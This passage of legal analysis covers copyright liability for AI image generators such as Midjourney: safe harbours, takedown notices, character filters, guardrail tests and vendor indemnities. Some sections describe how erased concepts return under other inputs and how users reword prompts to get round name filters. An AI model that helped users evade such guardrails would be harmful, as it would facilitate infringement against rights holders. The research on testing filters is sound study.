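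The safe harbour's condition about control and profit uses almost the same words as the test for vicarious liability. Courts read "control" more narrowly in the safe harbour because nearly every website can delete material, so under a broad reading the safe harbour would protect almost nobody. Midjourney admits in its answer that it can moderate users' prompts, but that isn't enough to disqualify it. The studios would have to show that Midjourney has "substantial influence" over what users do.

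When the record companies asked for a rehearing, the Second Circuit explained in September 2025 that there are two ways to show such influence. One is strict editorial control, as in a 2002 case about a company that gave websites detailed instructions on layout and content. The other is encouraging users to infringe. Vimeo's founder had invited people to film themselves miming to songs, and the court saw some merit in the argument that Vimeo should lose its protection for this, but the record companies had waived it. The studios could make the same argument against MiniMax, which advertised with their characters.

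The studios' better argument against Midjourney is that its system determines nearly everything about how each picture looks. No website in these cases had that much influence, although the courts were discussing pressure on users, not software that draws for them. The studios would also have to prove that Midjourney profited directly from the infringement. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the infringement draws subscribers and doesn't count flat, periodic payments for the service as direct profit, so Midjourney's pricing tiers would matter again.

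### The takedown notices that the studios didn't send

Midjourney says that Disney and Universal could and should have used its takedown procedure, giving the web address of each picture they objected to. The users who made the pictures could then have responded. Instead, according to Midjourney, the studios made sweeping allegations and went to court.

A copyright owner doesn't have to send a notice before suing. The Copyright Office says a company never has to comply with one either, because removing the material is only a condition of keeping the safe harbour. Midjourney's complaint about the missing notices therefore depends on its claim to the safe harbour, which is weak for generating images and uncertain for the gallery.

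Takedown also works badly when users can immediately generate the same character again. A notice has to give the company enough information to find the infringing material, often a web address. The company then has to remove only that copy. Within four days, Shutterstock removed a picture from the two addresses McGucken had listed, and the Second Circuit considered that sufficient even though he said thumbnails had stayed on its partners' websites for months.

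Once an ordinary hosting website removes a picture, it reappears only if someone uploads it again, but a subscriber on Midjourney's cheapest plan could generate roughly 200 new images of Yoda before the first was removed, even if Midjourney acted as quickly as Shutterstock. The studio would need to send a separate notice for each image, and it can't identify images it can't see, such as those in a private gallery.

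*From safe harbours to AI harbours* argues that Congress designed section 512 around passive intermediaries and that generative AI upsets that assumption. The article proposes keeping conditional immunity but adapting the conditions. Michael Goodyear's "notice and revision" proposal is one way to do that, since a notice would lead the developer to change the system and not just delete a picture. Courts can't easily reach that result under section 512's present wording.

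Notices still have some uses. A studio can use them to clear a gallery of pictures that advertise what the generator can do, and it doesn't need a copyright registration to send one. If the vendor ignores a notice, it loses the safe harbour for that picture, and the studio may be able to use the refusal as evidence of wilfulness. *Grecco v. Twitter* suggests that ignored notices may also support a contributory claim, though that is doubtful after *Cox*. A studio can also use repeated notices about one account to test whether the vendor really closes repeat infringers' accounts. Once it has sent a notice, the studio can ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify the user, which would help it sue someone selling Minion T-shirts, for example.

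The procedure also gives users some protection. The person who made the debt-collecting Mickey can send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake. The vendor restores the picture after 10 to 14 business days unless Disney sues the user. If Disney knowingly misrepresented the parody as infringing, it could owe the user damages and legal costs.

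## Filters that block characters, and what they do to liability

A filter is meant to keep a picture of a copyrighted character such as Yoda from reaching anyone, whereas a takedown notice can remove the picture only after the generator has made it. Vendors can add a filter at almost any stage, from choosing the training pictures to checking the finished output, and the studios want a court to order Midjourney to add one. Filters reduce the number of copyrighted characters that users get, but they let many through and block some pictures that users are entitled to make. A vendor that installs one may also be giving the studios evidence against itself.

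### Taking the character out of the model

The most thorough measure is to remove every picture of the character from the training collection. For an existing model, this means training a replacement from scratch, which is extremely expensive, and the new model may still produce the character. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) describes CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. The collection contained no unlicensed studio pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produced something very like him. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, got SpongeBob SquarePants from a version of the same model.

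A developer therefore has to decide how much to remove from the training data. If it removes only comics and film stills of Spider-Man, photos of people dressed as him for Halloween will remain. Removing everything related to spiders, comic books, or red and blue costumes might get rid of him, but the model would also lose a lot of other material.

With this method, a developer could keep the Mickey Mouse cartoons published up to 1930 and remove the later ones, so that a user who typed "Mickey Mouse" would be more likely to get the version that anyone may copy. But someone would have to date the pictures, and fan drawings and theme-park photographs would often show the modern face.

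A cheaper approach is concept erasure, which suppresses a character in a model that has already learned to draw it. Developers usually do this by adjusting the layers that connect the prompt's words to parts of the picture. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on a single processor, with little effect on the celebrities it was meant to keep. The method in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) needs no extra training, and it suppressed Snoopy but left the model able to draw ordinary dogs.

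Those results come from the methods' own inventors. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) compared several methods and found that erasure works reliably against basic text prompts, but that erased concepts often return with other kinds of input. In the least favourable tests, where the tester had full access to the model's files, they returned more than 90% of the time. This weakness matters a great deal for a downloadable model, which users can also retrain, but much less for a hosted service such as Midjourney, whose subscribers never get the files. A vendor that erases Shrek before releasing a downloadable model protects users who would have generated him by accident, but does little to stop those who are determined to generate him.

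### Screening the request and the picture

Other filters act on the model's input or output without changing the model itself. A name filter compares the prompt with a list and refuses any prompt that contains a listed name, such as "Darth Vader". This takes little computation and works well when the user names the character. It doesn't catch a Minion that the user describes without naming, a Spider-Man that the model produces without being asked for one, or an uploaded picture of Shrek.

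A filter on character names also stops lawful requests. It blocks users who want Mickey Mouse as a debt collector or as he looked in 1928, because they have to name him. Some characters also have ordinary names, so a list that includes Elsa could block a birthday card for a child called Elsa.

Prompt rewriting is a less blunt method, in which a language model turns the request into a more generic description for the generator to draw. OpenAI adopted this for its DALL·E 3 generator. However, the new description can still closely match the character. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) imitated OpenAI's system by giving that system's instructions to another model. When they asked it to rewrite "Mario", it described a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls.

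A negative prompt lists what the picture should not contain. At each step of removing noise, the software gets two estimates from the model, P for the prompt and N for the negative prompt, and combines them as N + w(P − N). A common setting for w is 7.5, which pushes the picture well away from whatever the negative prompt describes. If the user asks for a video game plumber and the vendor adds "Mario, red hat" as a negative prompt, the result should still be a plumber but look less like Mario. The vendor first has to work out that Mario is the character to avoid, which is easy only if the user has named him.

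Finally, a second program can examine the finished picture and withhold it if it recognises a protected character. This is the only filter that can catch all the infringing examples, because it works regardless of how the character got into the picture. But the program must be trained to recognise Spider-Man, so a vendor that relies on it can't remove him from its system altogether.

Recognising a character is also different from deciding that a picture infringes. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that software has no formula for determining when two works are substantially similar in the legal sense. A filter strict enough to catch every near-copy of Mickey Mouse will probably block other cartoon mice too.

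An output checker could in principle allow the older Mickey. It would have to accept the white gloves but reject the late-1930s eyes and the *Fantasia* hat. Someone would also have to update the rules every January 1, when copyright expires on another year's cartoons. A vendor that only wants to avoid a legal complaint from Disney has little reason to do this when it could block every Mickey.

Parody is harder still, because whether the debt-collecting Mickey is fair use depends on what the user means by it and does with it, and the picture shows neither. The table roughly shows what each filter would do in the five example cases.

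| Filter | Named (Vader) | Described (Minion) | Unasked (Spider-Man) | Uploaded (Shrek) | Lawful parody (Mickey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | Sometimes stops it | Usually stops it | Usually stops it | Rarely stops it | Often spoils it |
| Erasing the concept | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Spoils it |
| Blocking names | Almost always | No | No | No | Blocks it |
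| Rewriting prompts | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Spoils it |
| Negative prompts | Sometimes | Only if the vendor identifies the character | Rarely | Rarely | Spoils it |
| Checking outputs | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Blocks it |

### Fifty characters and two scores

Luxi He, Yangsibo Huang and their colleagues seem to have run the first systematic test of such filters on copyrighted characters. They used five image models and one video model to try to produce 50 characters, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and the manga pirate Monkey D. Luffy.

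The researchers gave each result two scores. For the first, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, judged with 82.5% accuracy whether the output showed the character. The second measured whether the user still got roughly what they had asked for, using another program to estimate the probability that the picture showed the character's general traits, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey. Without the second score, a vendor could get a perfect result by returning a random picture every time.

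Most of the detailed testing used Playground v2.5, an openly available model. With no filter, typing a character's name produced about 30 of the 50 characters. A description of about 60 words that left out the name still produced about 48% of them, and for some characters two ordinary keywords were enough. The next table shows the filters' effects when the prompt began as a name, averaged over three runs.

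| Filter on Playground v2.5 | Characters detected, out of 50 | Match with the general request, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Negative prompt alone | 20.7 | 0.72 |
| Rewriting alone | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewriting and negative prompt | 4.3 | 0.81 |

Rewriting the prompt alone failed more often when the new prompt kept words that people commonly use with the character's name. Adding only the words "Copyrighted character" to the negative prompt did not change the number of characters detected. The best results came from a negative prompt that included the character's name and ten associated keywords.

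The combination also worked on the three other image models for which He and colleagues report results, cutting the number of characters from between 25 and 34 to between 2 and 5. It worked less well on the video model, where the number fell from 28 to 11. They couldn't test it on DALL·E 3, which doesn't let users set negative prompts.

These results are impressive for a method that doesn't change the model, but they probably overstate how well it works, for two reasons. The test assumed that the vendor already knew which character to steer away from, and the second score counts any cartoon mouse as a good answer to a request for Mickey. Many users might be content with a generic mouse, but it wouldn't work for the parodist, whose joke about Disney depends on people recognizing the debt collector as Mickey.

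### Fourteen newer models

In March 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues ran a larger test, described in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*. They work for Sony, which owns film and game characters. Their 1,809 prompts covered 201 subjects, including superheroes, cartoon and video game characters, celebrities and company logos. Some prompts named the subject and others only described it. A separate model checked whether each picture contained anything recognisable.

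| Model | Prompts refused | Prompts that produced something recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% |
| Stability AI's hosted Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1% | 41% |
| FLUX.1-dev (downloadable) | 0% | 34% |

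The two Amazon models and Runway's refused about 80% of the prompts that named their subject. Most of the named prompts they accepted were for logos, so they refused named characters nearly every time. They were much more likely to accept prompts that described the subject without naming it. None of the three downloadable models refused any prompts. Across all 14 models, about half the prompts with a name and 27 to 28% of those without one produced something recognisable.

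Refusal rates alone are a poor measure of how careful a vendor is. DALL·E 3 refused fewer prompts than OpenAI's newer GPT Image 1 but produced recognisable subjects less than half as often. The most likely explanation is that DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts without telling the user, so its main filter doesn't show up as a refusal.

The percentages are approximate and cover logos and celebrities as well as characters. Hoag and colleagues chose the best of 14 models as their judge, but it was right only 67.7% of the time in a trial on 14,809 labelled pictures. That may understate its ability, because the labels recorded whether a picture showed one particular subject, while the judge checked for any character, logo or celebrity. Even so, a vendor that used it as an output filter would withhold many harmless pictures. A program built to recognise a few hundred characters listed by the studios could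 probably do much better.

VN.ai tested Midjourney, which Sony's researchers had not, and published its first quarterly report in October 2026. The startup checks AI models for copyright problems, so it has a commercial interest in finding them. According to *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, an article on the Russian film news site Фильм Про, Midjourney's version 8.1 reproduced Hollywood studios' characters more often than any of the 14 other models tested. In 37% of text prompts, it also put characters in settings that could harm their owners' reputations, such as violent scenes. All 15 models produced protected characters at least once when the prompt didn't name them.

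### What vendors did when the studios complained

Midjourney says it had no duty to filter for the studios' works, but the studios say it refused to animate some of their characters for about two months.

When OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025, copyright owners had to ask the company to keep their characters out. Videos of famous characters spread immediately. On 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that owners would get more detailed control over how users could generate their characters, closer to the permission Sora already required before using a real person's likeness. He also warned that some videos that should be blocked would get through.

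Disney complained to Google in December 2025 about characters that Google's AI tools produced. Google said it would keep talking to Disney and pointed to controls it already offered copyright owners, such as the system that finds their material on YouTube. In the March 2026 test, Google's two Imagen models refused requests for superheroes and villains more than three times as often as requests in any other category. They hardly ever refused anything else, which suggests that Google was filtering for particular owners or franchises rather than for copyrighted characters in general.

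Disney and other studios sent letters to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in February 2026, after users of its Seedance 2.0 video generator made clips of the studios' characters. ByteDance said it was strengthening its safeguards. VN.ai's report offers some outside support for this, finding that the later Seedance 2.5 had clearly improved after the letters but still produced protected characters.

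The studios can use this evidence against Midjourney, which would find it hard to argue that filtering is impractical when several competitors do it, two of them started or tightened it after complaints, and Midjourney apparently did some of it too. But Midjourney can use the same tests to argue that no vendor has found a filter that works reliably.

### What a missing filter proves

Under *Grokster* and *Cox*, a missing filter can't prove intent without other evidence, such as the vendor encouraging people to infringe. If MiniMax had no filter for Spider-Man, that would strengthen the evidence of intent from its advertisements featuring the character.

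Switching off a filter hurts a vendor's defense more than never having built one. The maker of LimeWire, a file-sharing program, had developed a filter for copyrighted music but left it off by default. In *Arista Records v. Lime Group* (2011), a federal judge in New York treated this as a deliberate choice and as part of the evidence that the company intended its users to infringe. Midjourney's reported decision to resume animating the studios' characters looks similar. Its reason will matter, because a vendor that drops a filter for blocking too many lawful pictures is in a much better position than one that drops it to keep subscribers. Either way, the studios would need evidence that Midjourney encouraged infringement.

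Having a filter helps a vendor answer a claim that it encouraged infringement. Cox's warnings and suspensions counted in its favour, and refusing to draw Darth Vader discourages infringement more directly than emailing a warning afterwards. A filter wouldn't protect a vendor that blocked Vader's name but used him in its advertising, because the advertising would still encourage infringement.

A filter is no defence to direct infringement. It may also limit damages less than expected, because statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed. If users request characters from 100 films, 1,000 times per film, a filter that stops 95% of the requests prevents 95,000 pictures but still lets through about 50 per film. If those pictures infringe, statutory damages are still based on 100 works.

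The filter is still worth having because it makes it harder for the studios to prove wilfulness and so to claim the higher maximum. A court can also take the vendor's efforts into account when it chooses a figure below the maximum.

### Good faith and control

A filter can help a vendor show good faith against a claim of contributory infringement, but it is also evidence of control, which supports a claim of vicarious liability. A vendor's lawyer might therefore conclude that it is safer not to filter at all.

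For a hosted service, that would usually be bad advice, because the studios have plenty of other evidence of control. An effective filter reduces the infringement that Midjourney could be liable for. It also weakens the argument that Midjourney profits from infringement, because few people who want pictures of Darth Vader will pay for a service that blocks them.

Partial filters carry more risk. Under *Napster*, a vendor that blocks one studio's characters can be asked why it didn't block another's. After Napster installed a filter in 2001, the trial judge ordered the service to stay offline until the filter let nothing through, although Napster said the filter was already more than 99% effective. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order the following year. Napster was blocking copies of identified recordings, which is far easier than recognising every possible drawing of Shrek. If a court held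 image generators to the same standard, probably none of them could stay open.

A vendor might also worry that adding a filter after a studio's letter would look like an admission of fault. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff generally can't use precautions taken after the harm to prove that the defendant was at fault. But the plaintiff can use them to prove control, or to prove that precautions were feasible, if the defendant disputes either point. A vendor that adds a filter and then tells the court that filtering is impossible would probably lose the rule's protection.

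With a downloadable model, supervising users can increase the vendor's risk of liability. A vendor that cleans the training data, erases characters before release, or includes a filter that users can remove shows good faith without gaining control over users afterwards. But if it designs the model to report prompts back or to stop working when it detects a character such as a Minion, it acquires the kind of control that vicarious liability requires. The vendor therefore has a legal reason to choose the design with less supervision, even if more supervision would prevent more infringement.

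### Writing a filter into a court order

The studios want an injunction requiring "appropriate" protection measures. A federal injunction has to state its terms specifically, and "appropriate" leaves unclear whether Midjourney must block names, check outputs or retrain its models. An order to remove the studios' works from the training data would be more specific, but the CommonCanvas example suggests that the retrained models could still produce some of the characters.

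Alkhatib and colleagues offer a better starting point, although they were writing for computer scientists, not judges. They argue that developers should measure what a model produces instead of trying to prove what it has forgotten. Their definition sets a minimum share of ordinary requests that must still get an acceptable result and a minimum share of forbidden requests that must fail. A court order could require, for example, that 98% of unrelated prompts still work and that 95% of prompts for listed characters don't produce them. The first requirement would protect users who want something unrelated, such as a picture of a lighthouse. An independent tester could check both requirements without seeing inside the model.

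This would be much easier to enforce than a duty to be "appropriate", but someone would still have to decide what counts as producing a character. The percentages also hold only if the test prompts resemble what people type. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages become unreliable when users deliberately look for gaps. Disney is also unlikely to consider a 5% rate a success, since 5% of ten million prompts is 500,000 pictures.

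Parodies would need separate treatment, because any test based on appearance would block the debt-collecting Mickey too. A court could require Midjourney to let users appeal a refusal. That would help a cartoonist who is willing to wait, but probably not someone who wants to post a joke the same afternoon.

### Proposals to let safeguards decide

Because present law gives filters such an uneven role, some scholars would make them central. Peter Menell and David Nimmer argued in 2007 that courts should decide secondary copyright liability with a test from product liability law, known as reasonable alternative design. The test has two steps:

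1. Could the company have adopted a safer design when it released the product?
2. Would the reduction in harm have outweighed the loss of usefulness?

Menell and Nimmer thought Sony would still have won the Betamax case, because the available changes to the recorder would have hurt legitimate users and prevented little harm.

An image generator could easily fail this test. By 2024, He and Huang's team had shown that two inexpensive measures could stop most characters with little loss of usefulness, at least by the team's own generous score. A vendor that hosts its generator can also change the design at any time, so a court could look beyond the original release and ask whether the vendor tried to find weaknesses in its own filters, let outside researchers test them, and closed the accounts of repeat infringers.

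The second step would give lawful users some protection, because a filter that blocks parodies and the 1928 Mickey makes the product less useful. How much would depend on who represented their interests. A studio can produce evidence of lost licence fees, but nobody can easily estimate the value of parodies that a filter prevented.

The test would be hard to apply. Filters improve so quickly that a reasonable design in March might look careless by December, and vendors disclose little about how theirs work. Small developers would also find it much harder than Google or Amazon to pay for the necessary testing. A test that covered design would also apply to the makers of downloadable models, who currently face little risk of secondary liability.

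*Cox* is a bigger obstacle. It limits contributory liability to inducement and services tailored to infringement, and a careless design is neither. A federal appeals court came close to this approach in the *Aimster* file-sharing case in 2003, when it said that a service with substantial infringing uses had to show that reducing them would have been disproportionately costly. However sensible that test may be, lower courts can't adopt it for contributory claims, so Congress would have to enact it.

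Congress could also remove the dilemma about control by protecting vendors from vicarious liability if they maintain reasonable safeguards. This is probably the most useful version of the idea. It would resemble the hosting safe harbour, but with a duty to filter pictures instead of taking them down. Vendors would no longer fear that a better filter would count against them. The studios would want Congress to set the standard high, and they would lose a claim that *Cox* left intact.

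Goranin suggests that precautions might help determine who caused the copy. Judges could apply this idea to direct infringement without any new law, since volitional conduct is already an issue there. It makes most sense when a user has deliberately got round a filter. If Midjourney blocks the name "Darth Vader" and the user keeps rewording the request until the character appears, that user has done much more to cause the copy than someone who got the character by typing the name once.

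Treating the user as the one who made the copy makes less sense as a general reward for vendors that build filters. An illustrator who tries hard not to copy but draws a Minion anyway has still infringed. If the generator returns Spider-Man to a user who asked only for a superhero fight, the filter has failed and the user hasn't bypassed it. The vendor's effort in building the filter is a reason to lower the damages, but not to shift responsibility for the copy to the user.

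## Indemnities, terms of service and licences

Courts decide who is liable to a studio. Vendors and their customers can't change that by contract, but they can agree which of them ultimately pays. They usually do this with an indemnity, a contractual promise to pay another party's legal costs and damages.

Suppose a firm prints an AI-generated Shrek in a brochure, and the tool's vendor has promised to indemnify the firm. Universal can still sue the firm, win damages and get an order to withdraw the brochure. The firm can then ask the vendor to cover the bill, but it still owes Universal the money if the vendor goes bankrupt or refuses to pay. The court held H. L. Green liable for bootlegs sold in its stores even though the company that sold them had agreed to indemnify Green.

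Customers still bear some losses even when the vendor pays. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement covers sums "payable to a third party", so a customer that had to reprint a brochure would pay for the reprint itself.

### Who gets an indemnity, and for how much

Vendors mostly reserve these promises for businesses that pay them. Adobe (2026) indemnifies pictures from its Firefly generator only for business customers on two Creative Cloud plans. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover companies that build on its models through its API and ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers, but apparently not those on the cheaper ChatGPT Business plan. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment covers organisations that buy through its volume licences. In April, Google Cloud (2026) listed the image model Imagen and the video model Veo among its covered services. But the version of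 Google's clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* requires the customer to have paid for the service, and free credits don't count.

Getty Images and Shutterstock, which license stock photographs, also sell generated pictures with legal protection.

| Vendor | Who gets the indemnity | The most the vendor will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | Business customers on two Creative Cloud plans | $10,000 per picture or claim |
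| Microsoft | Volume-licensing customers | Depends on the customer's main agreement |
| Google Cloud | Customers who pay for a listed service | Depends on the customer's main agreement |
| OpenAI | API, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers | No cap |
| Getty Images | Paying users of its generator | $50,000 per picture; no cap on enterprise plans |
| Shutterstock | Enterprise customers, after a person has reviewed the picture | Depends on the customer's existing agreement |

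Adobe's $10,000 cap would cover little of the cost of a copyright defence. Its larger customers may be better covered, since Adobe's *PSLT* (2024), the terms for enterprise buyers of Adobe Express with Firefly, contain a similar indemnity and state no cap. OpenAI's 2025 agreement expressly exempted its output indemnity from any limit on liability. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, still lists indemnification as an exception to OpenAI's cap.

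Getty Images has changed the limits on its indemnity for AI-generated images. When it launched its generator in 2023, it offered uncapped indemnification with the standard licence. In January 2024 it released a version for its cheaper iStock brand with $10,000 of cover, according to TechTarget's *The need for tools such as Getty Generative AI by iStock*. Getty Images' *Generate new AI images or modify our creative imagery* now advertises $50,000 of cover per picture, with uncapped protection for enterprise customers.

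Getty also promises that its generated pictures will contain no recognisable characters. It trains only on licensed pictures, and its chief product officer said of the iStock version, "We know everything that was in the training set." This makes copyrighted characters less likely but doesn't rule them out, since theme-park photographs were enough for CommonCanvas to draw Mickey Mouse. Getty probably has fewer such photographs among the pictures it clears for commercial use.

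Shutterstock relies on human review instead. When Shutterstock (2023) announced its indemnity, enterprise customers had to request it, and a reviewer checked each picture first. The company said that it didn't vet generated pictures in bulk, and that approved ones would get the same protection as the customer's other licensed images. A reviewer who spots Spider-Man in the background will presumably refuse, so the customer loses the picture but may avoid a lawsuit. If the customer never wanted the character, the review is probably more useful than a promise of compensation later.

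### Why the promises rarely reach famous characters

The four software companies differ on several exclusions, but none of them will pay for deliberate copying.

| | Adobe Firefly (Creative Cloud) | Microsoft | Google Cloud | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate infringement | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Customer switched off or evaded filters | No specific exclusion | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
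| Customer edited the picture | Not covered if the claim arises from the edit | Covered, unless the edit was likely to infringe | No specific exclusion | Not covered |
| Trademark claim over use in business | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Free use | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Adobe excludes deliberate copying through its rules on prompts. A customer must not enter a prompt "intended to generate Output that is substantially similar" to someone else's copyrighted work without the rights to it, and Adobe won't pay for outputs used in breach of its terms. Microsoft and OpenAI go further and exclude from their indemnities a picture that the customer *should have known* was likely to infringe. An advertising agency that published a picture of Darth Vader would find it very hard to claim that it didn't suspect the character belonged to someone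 else.

These indemnities are therefore most useful when the character is obscure, since a firm can be liable for copying a character it has never heard of. The vendor becomes less likely to pay as the character becomes more recognisable.

Vendors have a sound reason besides expense to exclude deliberate copying from their indemnities. If OpenAI promised to pay the damages of anyone sued after asking for Darth Vader, a studio could present the promise as active encouragement to infringe, the kind of evidence it needs after *Cox*.

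Studios also use many of their characters as trademarks, so a studio suing over an advertisement has an obvious reason to add a trademark claim. Microsoft's fourth condition requires that the claim "not allege" that the customer's commercial use of the picture violates a trademark. A strict reading would let the studio remove the customer's whole indemnity by adding one paragraph to its complaint. The more sensible reading is that Microsoft would defend the customer against the copyright claim but not the trademark claim. Adobe covers trademark claims up to its cap.

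Customers can also lose their indemnity by editing the picture, and hardly any advertisement uses a generated picture unchanged. Adobe excludes claims that *arise from* a change or from combining the picture with other material. If the generator drew Spider-Man and the firm merely added a slogan, the claim arises from the original picture, so the firm should keep its cover. OpenAI's exclusion is broader, because its indemnity doesn't apply "where" the customer modified the output or used it in combination with products or services from elsewhere. Read literally, this wording could remove protection from a customer who only cropped the picture. A customer would argue that the exclusion makes sense only if the change was connected to the infringement, but the wording contains no such limit.

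All four contracts require the customer to have the rights to what it uploads, so a firm that uploads Shrek without permission and asks for a new pose can't rely on the vendor to cover a resulting claim. Adobe's exclusion is narrower. It applies only if the upload alone would have led to the claim, so a customer who uploaded a photograph of an empty street and got Spider-Man swinging across it could still be covered.

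The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of vendor. Adobe lets customers use other companies' models inside its own software but doesn't indemnify the results, so a designer could make two similar pictures in the same program and have protection for only one. Adobe (2024) also excludes features still in beta, and OpenAI excludes its beta services too.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets extra requirements for businesses that build their own product on Microsoft's configurable services. They must include a standing instruction to the model not to infringe copyright, test their product for copied material, deal with any significant copying they find, and keep a report, which they must produce if they want Microsoft to defend a claim. Microsoft requires specific filters for text and code but only these general steps for images, even though it is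 much easier to get a picture of a character by accident than a page of a novel.

### An advertisement with Spider-Man in it

Suppose a firm publishes a generated advertisement without altering the picture. The character's owner sues only the firm, and only for infringing the copyright in one work. The court finds that the firm didn't infringe wilfully and awards $30,000, the top of the ordinary range of statutory damages. The firm's lawyers cost $70,000, so the total is $100,000.

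The result depends on the contract and on whether the firm asked for the character. The last column assumes that the generator drew an obscure cartoon character that the firm had no reason to recognise.

| Contract | Firm typed "Spider-Man" | Spider-Man appeared unasked | Obscure character appeared unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe, on a covered Creative Cloud plan | Firm pays $100,000 | Adobe pays $10,000, firm $90,000 | Adobe pays $10,000, firm $90,000 |
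| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | Firm pays $100,000 | Firm probably pays $100,000 | OpenAI pays $100,000 |
| Midjourney | Firm pays $100,000 | Firm pays $100,000 | Firm pays $100,000 |

When the firm names the character, the outcome is the same under all three contracts. The firm's bill could also be much larger than $100,000, because a court might well find the infringement wilful. If the court awarded the $150,000 maximum for one work, the firm would owe $220,000 including its lawyers' fees.

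If Spider-Man appears unasked, the firm is innocent of asking for him but not of publishing him. Somebody there looked at the picture and approved it. OpenAI could reasonably refuse to pay because the firm should have known. Adobe's Creative Cloud terms have no such exclusion, so its small indemnity may be worth more to this firm than OpenAI's unlimited one. (Adobe does have one in its terms for Experience Cloud, a separate set of marketing products.)

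The Adobe figures assume that the $10,000 cap includes defence costs. Adobe's wording suggests this, because the cap applies to its "total maximum aggregate liability" for the picture. A customer could argue that the duty to defend is separate. If that argument succeeded, Adobe would pay the $70,000 in fees plus $10,000 of the damages, and the firm's share would fall to $20,000.

### Finding out whether a vendor pays

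Outsiders cannot easily tell how these promises work in practice, because a vendor and its customer can settle most of the important questions in private. Adobe requires exclusive control of the defence and the right to settle. OpenAI also controls the defence, and its 2025 agreement sends disputes with customers to arbitration, which is normally confidential. The public might never hear about it if OpenAI refused to pay because an agency should have recognised a character, or if it quietly paid the studio. A lack of reported disputes would therefore be weak evidence that vendors keep their promises.

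A published ruling on "should have known" would be valuable because much depends on its meaning. It could mean what a careful lawyer would have noticed, or what an ordinary marketing assistant would have. Both standards lead to the same result for Spider-Man, but they could easily lead to different results for a supporting character in a Japanese cartoon or a generic-looking green ogre with Shrek's ears. A firm that needs to rely on an indemnity would do well to keep its prompts and a record of who checked the picture.

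### When the user promises to pay the vendor

Under Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since May, users instead agree to cover the company's costs, including its lawyers' fees, if their use of the service or its pictures leads to a third-party claim. Midjourney supplies the pictures "as is" and gives no assurance that they don't infringe. The terms also prohibit users from trying to violate anyone's intellectual property rights.

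In the Spider-Man example, if the owner also sued Midjourney and Midjourney spent another $70,000 on lawyers, it could ask the firm for that money too, raising the firm's total to $170,000. Midjourney limits its own liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which is $120 on the cheapest plan and $1,440 on the most expensive.

*Yes, you can be sued by Midjourney for copyright infringement* quotes an older Midjourney clause about users who knowingly infringe and cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." Open Terms Archive's *Midjourney strengthens policies on intellectual property infringements* records that the company later explicitly banned infringement and threatened to ban infringing users permanently, whether or not the infringement had cost Midjourney anything. The present indemnity is wider than the older clause because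 it doesn't require the user to have known they were infringing.

Users' indemnity to Midjourney may be weaker than it looks. The terms apply only "to the extent permitted by law", and California courts tend to read an indemnity narrowly when the party seeking payment was itself at fault. A user who typed "superhero fight scene" and got Spider-Man would have a strong argument against paying, because Midjourney's own model supplied the character. Collecting would also be difficult. Most subscribers paying $10 a month couldn't cover a week of Midjourney's legal fees, and suing them would be bad publicity.

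Vendors that indemnify customers often ask for an indemnity in return, and the two can conflict. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires the customer to cover claims related to "Customer Content", which appears to include outputs, while OpenAI covers the customer for infringing outputs. OpenAI's service terms take priority in a conflict, so an innocent customer should be protected. Microsoft avoids the conflict more neatly by waiving the customer's duty to defend Microsoft whenever its own commitment to the customer applies.

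### A studio that never signed

Disney isn't a party to the contract between Midjourney and its subscribers, so the contract can't reduce Disney's rights. A term that makes users "responsible" for their pictures doesn't stop a studio from suing Midjourney. If a court decides that Midjourney made the copy, or is vicariously liable for a subscriber who did, Midjourney owes the damages and then has to try to recover them from the subscriber.

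Midjourney's terms grant it a permanent licence to reproduce and display whatever its users upload or generate, but users can't grant rights they don't have. A subscriber can license their own drawing of a lighthouse, but has no right to license Darth Vader. For the same reason, the clause that says users own their pictures gives a business little protection, because it is expressly subject to other people's rights.

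Some of the studios' employees may have accepted Midjourney's terms of service, and Brooklyn Law School lists "licensed use of the asserted works" among the seven defences that Midjourney raised against Warner Bros. Midjourney might argue that an animator who uploaded a picture of Superman licensed it under those terms. The studio would answer that an animator has no authority to license the character, and it would probably win. Even if it lost, the licence would cover only what that employee uploaded or generated, not the pictures that millions of other users made.

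The ban on infringement in Midjourney's terms is weak evidence against the claim that the company encouraged infringement. The ban would count for much more if Midjourney enforced it, as Cox enforced its own with warnings and suspensions.

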